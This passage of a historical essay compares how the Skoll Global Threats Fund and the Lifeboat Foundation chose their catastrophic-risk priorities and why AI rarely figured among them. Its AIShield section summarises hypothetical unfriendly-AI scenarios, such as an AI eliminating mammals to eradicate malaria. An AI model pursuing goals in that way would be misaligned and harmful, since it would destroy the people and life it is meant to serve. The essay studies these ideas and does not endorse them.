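Jeff Skoll started with money, whereas the Cambridge founders had a subject and a famous university but hardly any funds. In April 2009 Skoll committed $100 million to the Skoll Urgent Threats Fund, enough to fund the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI together for about 45 years at their later budgets. Strom (2009) quoted him in the *New York Times* report *New Foundation Takes Aim at Urgent Threats* as calling the sum "just a start".

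Skoll chose Larry Brilliant to run the fund. Brilliant had helped lead the World Health Organization's campaign against smallpox in India, and then ran Google's charitable arm, Google.org. The next January, the fund replaced "Urgent" in its name with "Global" to emphasize that the five threats it focused on could cause catastrophes worldwide. These were climate change, pandemics, water scarcity, nuclear proliferation and conflict in the Middle East.

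### How Skoll chose the threats

For ten years Skoll had funded social entrepreneurs, people who start organizations to solve social problems. Brilliant described what changed Skoll's plans in an interview, Spencer and Brilliant's *Your Dharma is to Make the World Better* (2018). He and Skoll had traveled in India, where they saw children drinking from a stream that another child was using as a toilet a hundred yards upstream. After the trip, Skoll said that five things could "bring humanity to its knees and ruin all the good work" that people were trying to do.

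Skoll gave much the same reason at the launch. He told Strom that certain issues had "emerged very clearly" in the previous five years or so. If nobody got ahead of them soon, he said, improving women's lives, saving species and educating girls "won't really matter". Sally Osberg, who ran the Skoll Foundation, added in the announcement that the five threats made it much harder to work on poverty, health and human rights.

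A threat therefore had to be serious enough to undo other good work, and its seriousness had to be visible already. AI might have met the first condition, since a hostile AI would undo work such as girls' education, but it would have failed the second because in 2009 the AI researchers' own panel had just reported its skepticism.

The list also matched what Skoll and Brilliant already knew. Skoll's film company had made *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's documentary about climate change, and Skoll was an adviser to the Ploughshares Fund, which works against nuclear weapons. His foundation and Google.org had together given $11 million to a group that looked for new viruses in African hunters and the animals they killed. Nothing suggests that anyone alerted Skoll to the risk from AI the way Tallinn alerted Price in the Copenhagen taxi.

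### Brilliant's use of "existential"

In *Sustainable Humanity*, a lecture at the University of Michigan in March 2011, Brilliant (2011) spoke repeatedly of "existential threats", a term he used for more than extinction. His examples included economic meltdowns and food shortages, and his standard was whether his generation would leave the next one a world at least as good as the one it had inherited. A long worldwide depression is an existential threat by that standard but not by Bostrom's, because people could recover from it.

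Two of the fund's five subjects fail a standard based on extinction or permanent collapse. Water scarcity can ruin farmers and drive people from their homes, and a war in the Middle East can kill hundreds of thousands, but neither could plausibly end humanity by itself. They would count only as possible causes of a larger catastrophe. Brilliant often linked them to larger dangers in this way. According to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Larry Brilliant Visits the Ethics Center*, he pointed out that India, China and Pakistan all have nuclear weapons and all depend on water from the Himalayan snowpack.

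The other three would stay on the list in a narrower form. Climate change would qualify because of its most extreme scenarios, and pandemics mainly because of engineered diseases.

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Bruce Lowry on November 5, 2014* (2014), Lowry, the fund's director of policy and communications, said that its main nuclear concern was a peaceful settlement with Iran. Iran had no nuclear weapon, but the fund worried that getting one would destabilize the region and lead Turkey, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to seek their own. Lowry said most analysts considered Iran and South Asia more urgent than further cuts to the US and Russian arsenals. A funder worried about the end of civilization would still work on nuclear weapons but would probably reverse that order, because the two largest arsenals could do by far the most damage.

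People interested in existential risk noticed the difference. *Skoll World Forum* (XiXiDu 2012), posted on the online forum LessWrong in April, listed the fund beside the Singularity Institute as an organization concerned with existential risk. One reader replied that nuclear proliferation was the only truly global risk on the fund's list worth addressing. This reader argued that conflict in the Middle East mattered globally only as a trigger for proliferation, and that pandemics were nothing new. Another answered that the world had simply been lucky since 1918.

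The reader's objection is fair only if risks should be judged by whether they could cause extinction. Skoll wanted to protect work already under way, and a drought that closes a thousand schools harms that work even if it poses no threat of extinction.

### Five features the threats had in common

In the *Fortune* article *How to prevent the next global crisis*, Brilliant (2010) described five features that made the threats hard to deal with. He thought most of these features also applied to problems outside the fund's list, such as a collapse of the financial system. The last column of the table gives a judgment about AI at the time.

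| Feature | Brilliant's example | Did AI share it around 2010? |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to communicate | The WHO's pandemic scale measured spread, but people took it for deadliness | Yes: many people knew the subject from films about killer robots |
| Uncertain | Climate scientists give ranges, but voters want exact numbers | Yes, and more so: there was no data from which to calculate a range |
| Improbable in any one period | Influenza experts saw a 10% chance of a serious pandemic in ten years | Yes for the next decade; opinions varied widely about the century |
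| Short of leadership | Key parts of the United Nations had hardly changed in 60 years | Yes: no international body was responsible for it |
| Short of public will | Voters must give something up to prevent harm a generation away | Yes |

AI shared all five features, and Brilliant named another that would also have applied to it. In an interview about the new fund, NPR's *Will $100 Million Solve World's Problems?*, he said that all five of the fund's threats "have to be prevented", because nobody could safely wait for a nuclear explosion or a pandemic before acting. Supporters of the permanence argument made the same point about AI.

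But these features explain why societies respond badly to a danger. They don't show that the danger is real, since an imaginary threat could also be uncertain, unpopular and hard to explain. The resemblance would have been a reason to take AI seriously only after someone had shown that AI could cause a catastrophe.

The resemblance is weakest on uncertainty. Brilliant meant uncertainty that scientists can measure. He called climate change perhaps the most competently studied large-scale phenomenon in history, and complained that people used the remaining doubt as an excuse to do nothing. AI experts, by contrast, themselves doubted that there was a problem.

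Brilliant also argued that risks which look small individually add up, citing severe drought, rapid warming, a deadly pandemic and nuclear terrorism. If each had a 10% chance of happening in a given decade and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Adding an AI catastrophe with a 1% chance would raise the total to 35%, so leaving AI out would make little difference to the overall risk over ten years. The case for including it depended on considering a longer period or giving extra weight to permanent harm.

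### AI and the fund's written definition

The fund also had a written definition of a global threat, which is reproduced in Devex's directory entry *Skoll Global Threats Fund*. Such a threat could kill or disable very large numbers of people, or cause serious economic or social disruption around the world. No country could solve it alone. It was often non-linear, meaning that it might worsen suddenly, and it would probably become far harder to manage unless serious progress began within five to ten years.

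Someone who accepted the arguments for putting AI first could say that AI met all of these criteria. A hostile AI could kill very large numbers of people, and one country's caution would not protect it from another country's mistake. An intelligence explosion would be an extreme case of non-linear change. Even the deadline fits the argument for starting early, because it applied to when work had to start, not when the disaster would happen.

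The list did not come from the definition, though. Skoll had named his five threats by April 2009, and the list was the same three years later, when XiXiDu quoted the definition. The fund never seems to have used the definition to look for a sixth threat.

### Grants and staff

The fund made its first grants in January 2010. It gave $1 million to the Ploughshares Fund to win support among officials and the public for smaller nuclear arsenals, and $200,000 to J Street, which promotes a peaceful settlement between Israelis and Palestinians. The Ploughshares grant was almost as large as MIRI's annual budget. According to its tax return, the fund gave away roughly $10 million in 2011, mostly for work on climate change.

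InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that tracks donors, counted $67 million in grants from 2010 to 2016. These were some of the larger recipients:

| Recipient | Total, 2010–2016 | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Climate Reality Project, founded by Al Gore | $10 million | Climate change |
| Ploughshares Fund | $3 million | Nuclear weapons |
| Task Force for Global Health | $2.9 million | Mostly detecting outbreaks |
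| Chiang Mai University, Thailand | $2.1 million | Detecting disease |
| Children's Hospital of Boston | $1.6 million | Mostly influenza |
| J Street Education Fund | $1.3 million | Conflict in the Middle East |
| International Society for Infectious Diseases | $1.3 million | Infectious disease |

The fund also gave $700,000 to Global Zero, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, partly for work on taking missiles off high alert. In GCRI's model of accidental nuclear war, lower alert levels appeared to reduce the risk considerably. GCRI's own grant was about $1 of every $7,700 the fund gave away.

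By September 2013 the fund had 13 staff members, about as many as the Future of Humanity Institute. Four of them worked on pandemics. Their manager, Jennifer Olsen, described the program in GiveWell's *A conversation with Jennifer Olsen on September 23, 2013* (2013). Its aim was to end pandemics "in our lifetime" by finding outbreaks early and stopping them locally, and it had three parts:

- **Detect.** A program called Flu Near You contacted volunteers regularly to ask whether anyone in their household had any of ten symptoms. Many diseases begin with the same symptoms, so an unusual pattern might show up before anyone had identified the disease.
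- **Verify.** The fund worked with a network that trains epidemiologists, so that specialists near an outbreak could confirm it quickly.
- **Connect.** With the Gates and Rockefeller foundations, it paid for a project that helped regional disease-monitoring networks share data and methods.

Olsen could point to faster reporting of outbreaks. In 1996, newspapers first reported an outbreak about 170 days after it started, and by 2009 the delay was about 23 days. She thought it could eventually shrink to one or two times the incubation period, which is the time between infection and the first symptoms. If that meant eight days, health workers would start 15 days sooner than in 2009. For a disease whose cases double every five days, they would face an eighth as many cases.

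This work probably addressed existential risk better than the fund's standard required. Olsen said the same detection systems would work for a natural disease, a laboratory accident or a biological weapon. She knew of few other foundations working on pandemics, so the neglect argument applied to them too.

### The search for common solutions

The fund at first tried to address its threats together. According to its Devex entry, it "primarily" looked for problems common to several of them. It wanted the public and politicians to understand risk better, and it wanted more competent governance, broader coalitions, more open data and new ways to encourage long-term thinking. In 2013 Olsen still said the fund looked for solutions that would work across all its threats, and she mentioned governance, data sharing and information collected by ordinary citizens.

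Some of these might have helped with AI. Competent governments would be better at regulating it, and open data could make an AI project harder to hide. Others clearly would not have helped. Volunteers who can report a fever, for example, could hardly report an unsafe AI design.

The fund's closing report, as summarized in Giving Evidence's *What the Skoll Global Threats Fund learnt with its $100 million* (2017), described the search for common solutions as a false start, after which the fund tackled the threats one by one. This is useful evidence against an all-hazards approach, because no other organization of the period had tried one with so much money. But the fund was looking for common ways to change politics and public opinion, which differ greatly between flu and Iran, so we can learn little from its experience about physical precautions such as food stocks.

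### The record on AI

No known record shows that the fund considered AI. AI does not appear in the launch announcement, the written definition, Brilliant's *Fortune* article, his Michigan lecture, GiveWell's notes on Olsen or Open Philanthropy's notes on Lowry. Brilliant did talk about computers in the lecture, but as part of the "bucket full of solutions" that his generation was leaving to the young.

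The fund had contact with people who knew the arguments about AI risk. *Catastrophic Risk and Threats to the Global Commons* (Skoll Foundation, 2012) describes a session at the foundation's annual conference in Oxford in March 2012. The speakers included Brilliant and Ian Goldin, director of the Oxford Martin School, which had funded the Future of Humanity Institute. The description covers climate change, water, pandemics and nuclear proliferation. XiXiDu's post a week later shows that people worried about AI had heard of the fund, but it doesn't establish whether the fund knew about them. Nick Beckstead, who interviewed Lowry in 2014, was also a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, but they were discussing nuclear weapons.

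The fund's silence on AI does not show that it rejected AI as a priority. It did not accept unsolicited proposals, so MIRI could not have applied and received a written refusal. Skoll or Brilliant may have heard the case for AI in private and found it weak, or they may never have heard it. Their stated reasons for choosing the five threats are compatible with both possibilities.

In December 2017, while explaining to Spencer how Skoll had chosen the threats, Brilliant said that "now we should add other weapons, including cyber and weapons of mass destruction". He did not mention AI in that answer.

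### Closure

The fund closed at the end of 2017. Brilliant had stepped down as chief executive nearly three years earlier but still chaired the board. He told Spencer that Skoll had meant the fund to last five to seven years and that it had lasted almost nine. He said Skoll was consolidating his charities because he had too many board meetings to attend. The pandemic program became a separate organization called Ending Pandemics, with Brilliant as chairman and the Skoll Foundation as a major funder.

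Brilliant expected the foundation to absorb the other four subjects, but Cheney (2021) reported in *The Skoll Foundation broadens its strategy beyond social entrepreneurs* that the climate work had also become independent.

In its closing report, the fund said that building networks of people who worked on the same problem was promising for every threat. It had also learned to do more than give grants, for example by bringing donors together and leading some projects itself. It admitted that it needed to look beyond a progressive, American point of view.

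The fund had closed its Middle East program after a few years because the work was "unlikely to have any measurable impact in the near term". The reviewer at Giving Evidence, a friend of the man who had run the program, thought this lack of near-term impact should have been obvious from the start. The reviewer believed the fund had set itself an impossible task, since progress on such threats is often slow and hard to measure. The talks that ended Colombia's war with the FARC rebels, for example, took four years and probably produced few visible results until they succeeded.

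The same requirement would have counted heavily against AI safety. Olsen had said that the fund might not know for several years whether its pandemic work was succeeding, and that nobody could ever prove it had prevented a pandemic. But she could at least count the days it took to detect an outbreak. AI safety researchers had no comparable measure in 2013, and many of them did not expect the danger to arrive for decades.

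By 2021 the Skoll Foundation was using what it had learned from the fund in a new strategy. The strategy's five priorities were health systems and pandemics, climate change, fairer and more sustainable economies, effective government, and racial justice.

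## The Lifeboat Foundation

While the Skoll fund kept to five threats, the Lifeboat Foundation tried to have a program for every danger its members could name, including antimatter bombs. AI was on the list, but the list left out almost nothing, so AI's inclusion is weak evidence that the foundation made it a priority.

### From a space ark to fifteen programs

In an August 2007 interview, which appears in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Archive for the ‘lifeboat’ category*, spokesperson Philippe Van Nedervelde traced the foundation's origins to the September 11 attacks. The attacks convinced Eric Klien that advancing technology would let ever smaller groups do ever more damage. Klien had attended meetings of a nanotechnology group at MIT in the late 1980s, and he saw the attacks as an early sign of what such technology would make possible.

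Klien's first remedy was to escape Earth. According to *Missing the boat* (2005), by the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the foundation was advocating a "space ark" in case runaway nanorobots destroyed life on the planet. Klien had invited Aaronson to join the advisory board that October, but Aaronson declined. He thought the nanorobot danger was small, and that with events so unlikely nobody could tell whether a precaution would reduce the risk or increase it. He was more worried about climate change, the loss of forests and fresh water, and nuclear proliferation. All of these except forest loss were on Jeff Skoll's list three and a half years later.

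Many others accepted invitations to join the board, which had 221 members by October 2006, including Nobel Prize winners in physics, economics and literature, according to an archived copy of Wikipedia's *Lifeboat Foundation*. A board that large could lend the foundation its members' reputations, but it could hardly agree on how to order the foundation's priorities.

On August 17, 2006, the foundation announced four programs: BioShield, InfoShield, NanoShield and Space Habitats. It planned eleven more. Van Nedervelde told KurzweilAI that governments and corporations "only think short term", so some organization had to worry about the long term.

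### Where AI came on the list

AI was not among the first four. KurzweilAI's report named only two of the eleven, and AI was not one of them. Wikipedia's article from late 2006 listed AI and particle accelerator accidents as subjects of future programs that were still "in the works".

Asteroids moved up the Lifeboat Foundation's priorities faster. By January 2007, its blog described AsteroidShield as a current project. Of the 13 posts filed under "lifeboat" from then until August 21, six were about asteroids and none was mainly about AI. A few volunteers wrote the blog, so the count may reflect their interests more than any decision by the foundation.

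The Lifeboat Foundation's undated *FAQ* explains its thinking more fully. The page was probably written before January 2013, because it uses the name that the Singularity Institute dropped that month. The table lists the remedies the foundation supported and the dates by which it thought three of the dangers might arrive.

| Danger | What the foundation supported | When the danger might arrive |
|---|---|---|
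| Engineered viruses | BioShield, a $100 billion program to speed up antiviral technology; a ban on publishing dangerous genomes on US government websites | Already present |
| Nanotechnology | NanoShield, a network of sensors and defenses; space colonies and bunkers | By 2020 or sooner |
| Robotics and AI | The Singularity Institute's friendly AI proposal | As early as 2035 |
| Asteroids | A telescope survey; another group's plan to move an asteroid by 2015 | No date |
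| Global warming | Research such as the monitoring of glaciers | No date |
| Nuclear weapons | Faster removal of old Soviet weapons | No date |
| Antimatter bombs and accelerator accidents | Space colonies | No date |

The dates help explain why BioShield and NanoShield came before any program on AI. In its NanoShield report, the Lifeboat Foundation called biological weapons and new diseases probably "the most immediate danger facing life on earth". The report refers to Bill Frist as Senate majority leader, a post he left in January 2007, so that passage is probably about as old as the program. Because this ranking is by urgency, someone who expected AI to be the worst of the three dangers could still have accepted it if they thought AI safety research could wait, which people who made the early-start argument did not.

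Four of the seven rows list only other people's projects. The foundation's only answer to the danger from AI was to support the Singularity Institute. It therefore accepted the institute's proposal as the "best solution", without adopting the institute's view that AI should come before everything else.

### Speeding up the defenses

The foundation's general rule for dangerous technologies was to do "everything possible" to speed up defenses against them, because it thought slowing the technologies down was usually not feasible. It reasoned that one government could not stop the rest of the world, and that a world government strong enough to do so might become a tyranny.

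The Lifeboat Foundation made a few exceptions, which it called relinquishment. The US government had published the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, and the foundation objected that this was a recipe for a weapon. It also supported the US program that helped former Soviet states give up weapons. Both cases involved something specific to withhold or dismantle, and the foundation proposed nothing similar for AI.

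The rule works best when the defense is separate from the danger. A new vaccine protects people from a virus without making the virus spread faster. But friendly AI is also a very capable AI, and much of what its designers learn could help someone else build an unfriendly one.

"Speed up friendly AI" could mean speeding up safety research alone or speeding up capability research along with it, and the FAQ does not distinguish the two. Suppose researchers need 30 more years to learn how to build a very capable AI and 40 to learn how to make one safe. For the ten years in between, people could build a dangerous AI but not a safe one. Bringing only the safety date forward by five years would cut that period to five years, while bringing both dates forward by five years would leave it at ten and make it start sooner.

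Nanotechnology has a milder version of the problem. The foundation admitted that the owners of a NanoShield might use it to oppress people, and that a software bug or a hacker might make it destructive. It still supported the shield, with space colonies as a fallback.

The foundation's argument for colonies also depended on the kind of danger people were escaping. It estimated that Earth would need six million times as much security as a space colony to have the same chance of survival, because so many more people live on Earth. The figure is consistent with six billion people on Earth and about a thousand in a colony. If each person had a 1 in 10 billion chance per year of releasing a weapon that killed everyone around them, Earth would face a 45% risk each year and the colony a risk of 1 in 10 million. That reasoning fits Klien's original fear of small groups with terrible weapons, but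 it fails for a hostile AI, which could follow the colonists, as one of Aaronson's readers pointed out in 2005.

### AIShield

The foundation eventually gave AI its own program, AIShield. The program must have started after the Wikipedia article of late 2006, but the exact date is uncertain. *Lifeboat Foundation AIShield*, the current description by Bach, Berleant, Potapov and other board members, mentions MIRI by its new name and Elon Musk's concern about AI, so at least parts of it were written after the period when these organizations set their priorities.

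Bach and colleagues begin by claiming that the best defense against unfriendly AI is friendly AI. They then argue that the first human-level AI will probably not be friendly, because most AI developers are not trying to make it so and self-awareness might emerge by accident, perhaps somewhere on the internet. For that situation, they recommend giving such systems equal rights, checking advanced AIs often for signs of self-awareness, and treating animals better as an example for machines to follow.

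Those precautions assume that an AI would return good treatment. Yet the same document calls it a fallacy to expect an AI to have human psychology, since human emotions evolved and designers would have little reason to copy them. The danger it considers most important resembles Bostrom's giant calculator. An AI told to eradicate malaria, for example, might do so by eradicating all mammals. Equal rights would not prevent that. They might matter more for an AI that simulated a human brain, which the document treats as a possible exception.

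The document also contains the foundation's best case for covering every risk. Bach and colleagues argue that nobody can assign probabilities to what happens after machines surpass people, so it makes sense to identify as many dangers as possible and protect against them all. This is a reasonable approach to listing risks, but it doesn't help anyone decide how to divide a budget among them.

Elsewhere they write that every dollar spent on creating friendly AI could benefit an "almost uncountable" number of intelligent beings, since friendly AI would help with disease, hunger and energy. This is close to the remedy argument. Taken literally, it would be a strong reason to close most of the foundation's other programs and fund this one, but the foundation kept the others.

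In April 2015 the Lifeboat Foundation (2015) launched a chatbot to explain the risks and benefits of AI and to help develop methods for friendly AI. The foundation complained that most research on friendly AI produced only papers, which did not interest the public. It said it started the project because of recent warnings by Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, although it had supported the Singularity Institute's proposal years earlier.

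### Whether fifteen programs make a priority

A year after the 2006 announcement, a writer on the Lifeboat Foundation's blog, whom one commenter addressed as Tom, argued in "Risks Not Worth Worrying About" that no organization could act against dozens of risks on a small budget. The writer said an organization had to choose where it could do the most good, "even at the expense of ignoring other risks".

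Tom suggested three rules. Well-known political problems are hard to influence, so a small group should usually leave them to others. Natural dangers must be improbable, because people have survived them for a hundred thousand years. There is no point in worrying about a risk that nobody can change.

He recommended Laplace's law of succession for the second rule. It estimates the chance of something that has not yet happened as 1/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of periods without it. A hundred thousand years is 1,000 centuries, so the chance of a natural extinction in the next century would be 1 in 1,002, or about 0.1%. His estimate for asteroids was more specific, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million over the next century or so.

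Applying these rules strictly would have removed much of the foundation's list. Tom thought people could safely ignore particle accelerator accidents, which the foundation planned to address, because cosmic rays with far more energy had been hitting the Earth for billions of years. He gave low priority to asteroids, which an existing program covered, and to climate change. He considered nuclear war a special case because a small group could do little to prevent it but could prepare for it. His examples of things that would be deadly whoever released them were a virus, a self-replicating nanorobot and an unfriendly AI.

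But rules about probability can't settle priorities without an estimate of cost. Tom assumed that protection against asteroids would be expensive. That October Jason Matheny, a member of the foundation's advisory board, published a calculation that it would cost only about $2.50 for each year of life saved. One of the posts collected in the foundation's *Safeguarding Humanity* described this result as "pretty compelling". If Matheny was right, a very improbable danger could still deserve a program.

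One reader of Tom's post asked which risks he considered most important for the foundation. Another proposed that the foundation publish rough estimates of how much other organizations were spending on each problem, so that donors could avoid those that were already well funded. Nobody produced a ranking or the estimates. The argument turned to climate bills, and one commenter insisted that people in government did not listen to groups like theirs.

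Spreading money evenly can do much less good than concentrating it. Suppose a foundation has $150,000 for fifteen programs, and one of them does ten times as much good per dollar as each of the others. Giving $10,000 to each achieves 16% of what the whole sum would achieve in the best program. If the foundation has no idea which program is best, an even split does as well on average as picking one at random. But any reliable information about which programs are better is a reason to concentrate the money.

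Volunteers are different because they can't easily exchange their skills, as in Baum's example of the astronomers. A long list can help each specialist find something to do. This is the most sympathetic reading of Lifeboat's programs, but it means the list recorded the interests of the people who joined.

The foundation currently lists twelve programs alphabetically, so AIShield comes first. One program concerns aging, which is not a catastrophe as the other organizations use the word. The last, the X-Risks Network, is supposed to track progress against existential risks and find the most effective ways to reduce them.

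### What is known about the money

No known record breaks down the foundation's spending by program, so the best evidence of its priorities is what it said it was raising money for. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Launch of NanoShield Fund* (2008) announced a separate fund for nanotechnology in January 2008. The fund's first aim was to pay for a study by Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher who had shared the Lifeboat Foundation's 2006 Guardian Award (2006) with the computer scientist Bill Joy. Freitas had early evidence that machines might not be able to build diamond structures reliably at ordinary temperatures. If he was right, microscopic robots could not copy themselves well enough to threaten humanity.

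That was a sensible use of a small budget, because a single study would have cost far less than a defense and might have shown that one of the foundation's main worries was much less serious than it had thought. The fund is also the clearest sign that the foundation put nanotechnology ahead of AI when it asked for money.

A post on Lifeboat's blog in early 2008 reported that the Singularity Institute had raised more than $500,000 in 2007. It also reported that Lifeboat had received its largest single donation yet, without giving the amount. Even if Lifeboat had also raised $500,000 and divided it equally among fifteen programs, AI would have received about $33,000.

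Larger sums came in 2013, in bitcoin. Brian Cartmell, an entrepreneur, pledged 500 bitcoins, and in September the Lifeboat Foundation's *World’s first bitcoin endowment fund nears one hundred thousand dollars* (2013) reported that the fund was approaching $100,000. By November 22 it was worth $500,000, mostly because the price of bitcoin had soared, according to the foundation's *World’s first bitcoin endowment fund passes half a million dollars* (2013). The foundation said that once other donors had matched Cartmell's pledge, it would be interested in funding cryptography. It feared that a government with total surveillance could do things that might become existential threats. Cryptography was closer to Cartmell's field than to AIShield or BioShield, the 2006 programs that the money might otherwise have funded.

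What happened to the money afterwards is unclear. Protos' *Lifeboat Foundation’s donations are a blast from crypto past* reported that the foundation had received more than 1,100 bitcoins since 2013, from donors including Jaan Tallinn, and still held significant amounts. But Protos' *Lifeboat Foundation can’t explain where its crypto donations go* described the listed wallets as nearly empty and found no public proof of development work on the shields. It also reported that the foundation had last filed with the US tax authorities in 2016 and had been on their list of automatically revoked charities since 2020. The foundation may since have regained its tax-exempt status, because Gudsy's nonprofit directory page *Lifeboat Foundation* lists it as tax-exempt with a ruling date of August 2024.

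The foundation gave its 2023 Guardian Award to Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer. Around January 2025, it asked on its home page for help with "the early steps in constructing an AIShield". But in its $25,000 appeal at the end of that year, it mostly described books, blog posts and conferences, many of them about longevity and space.
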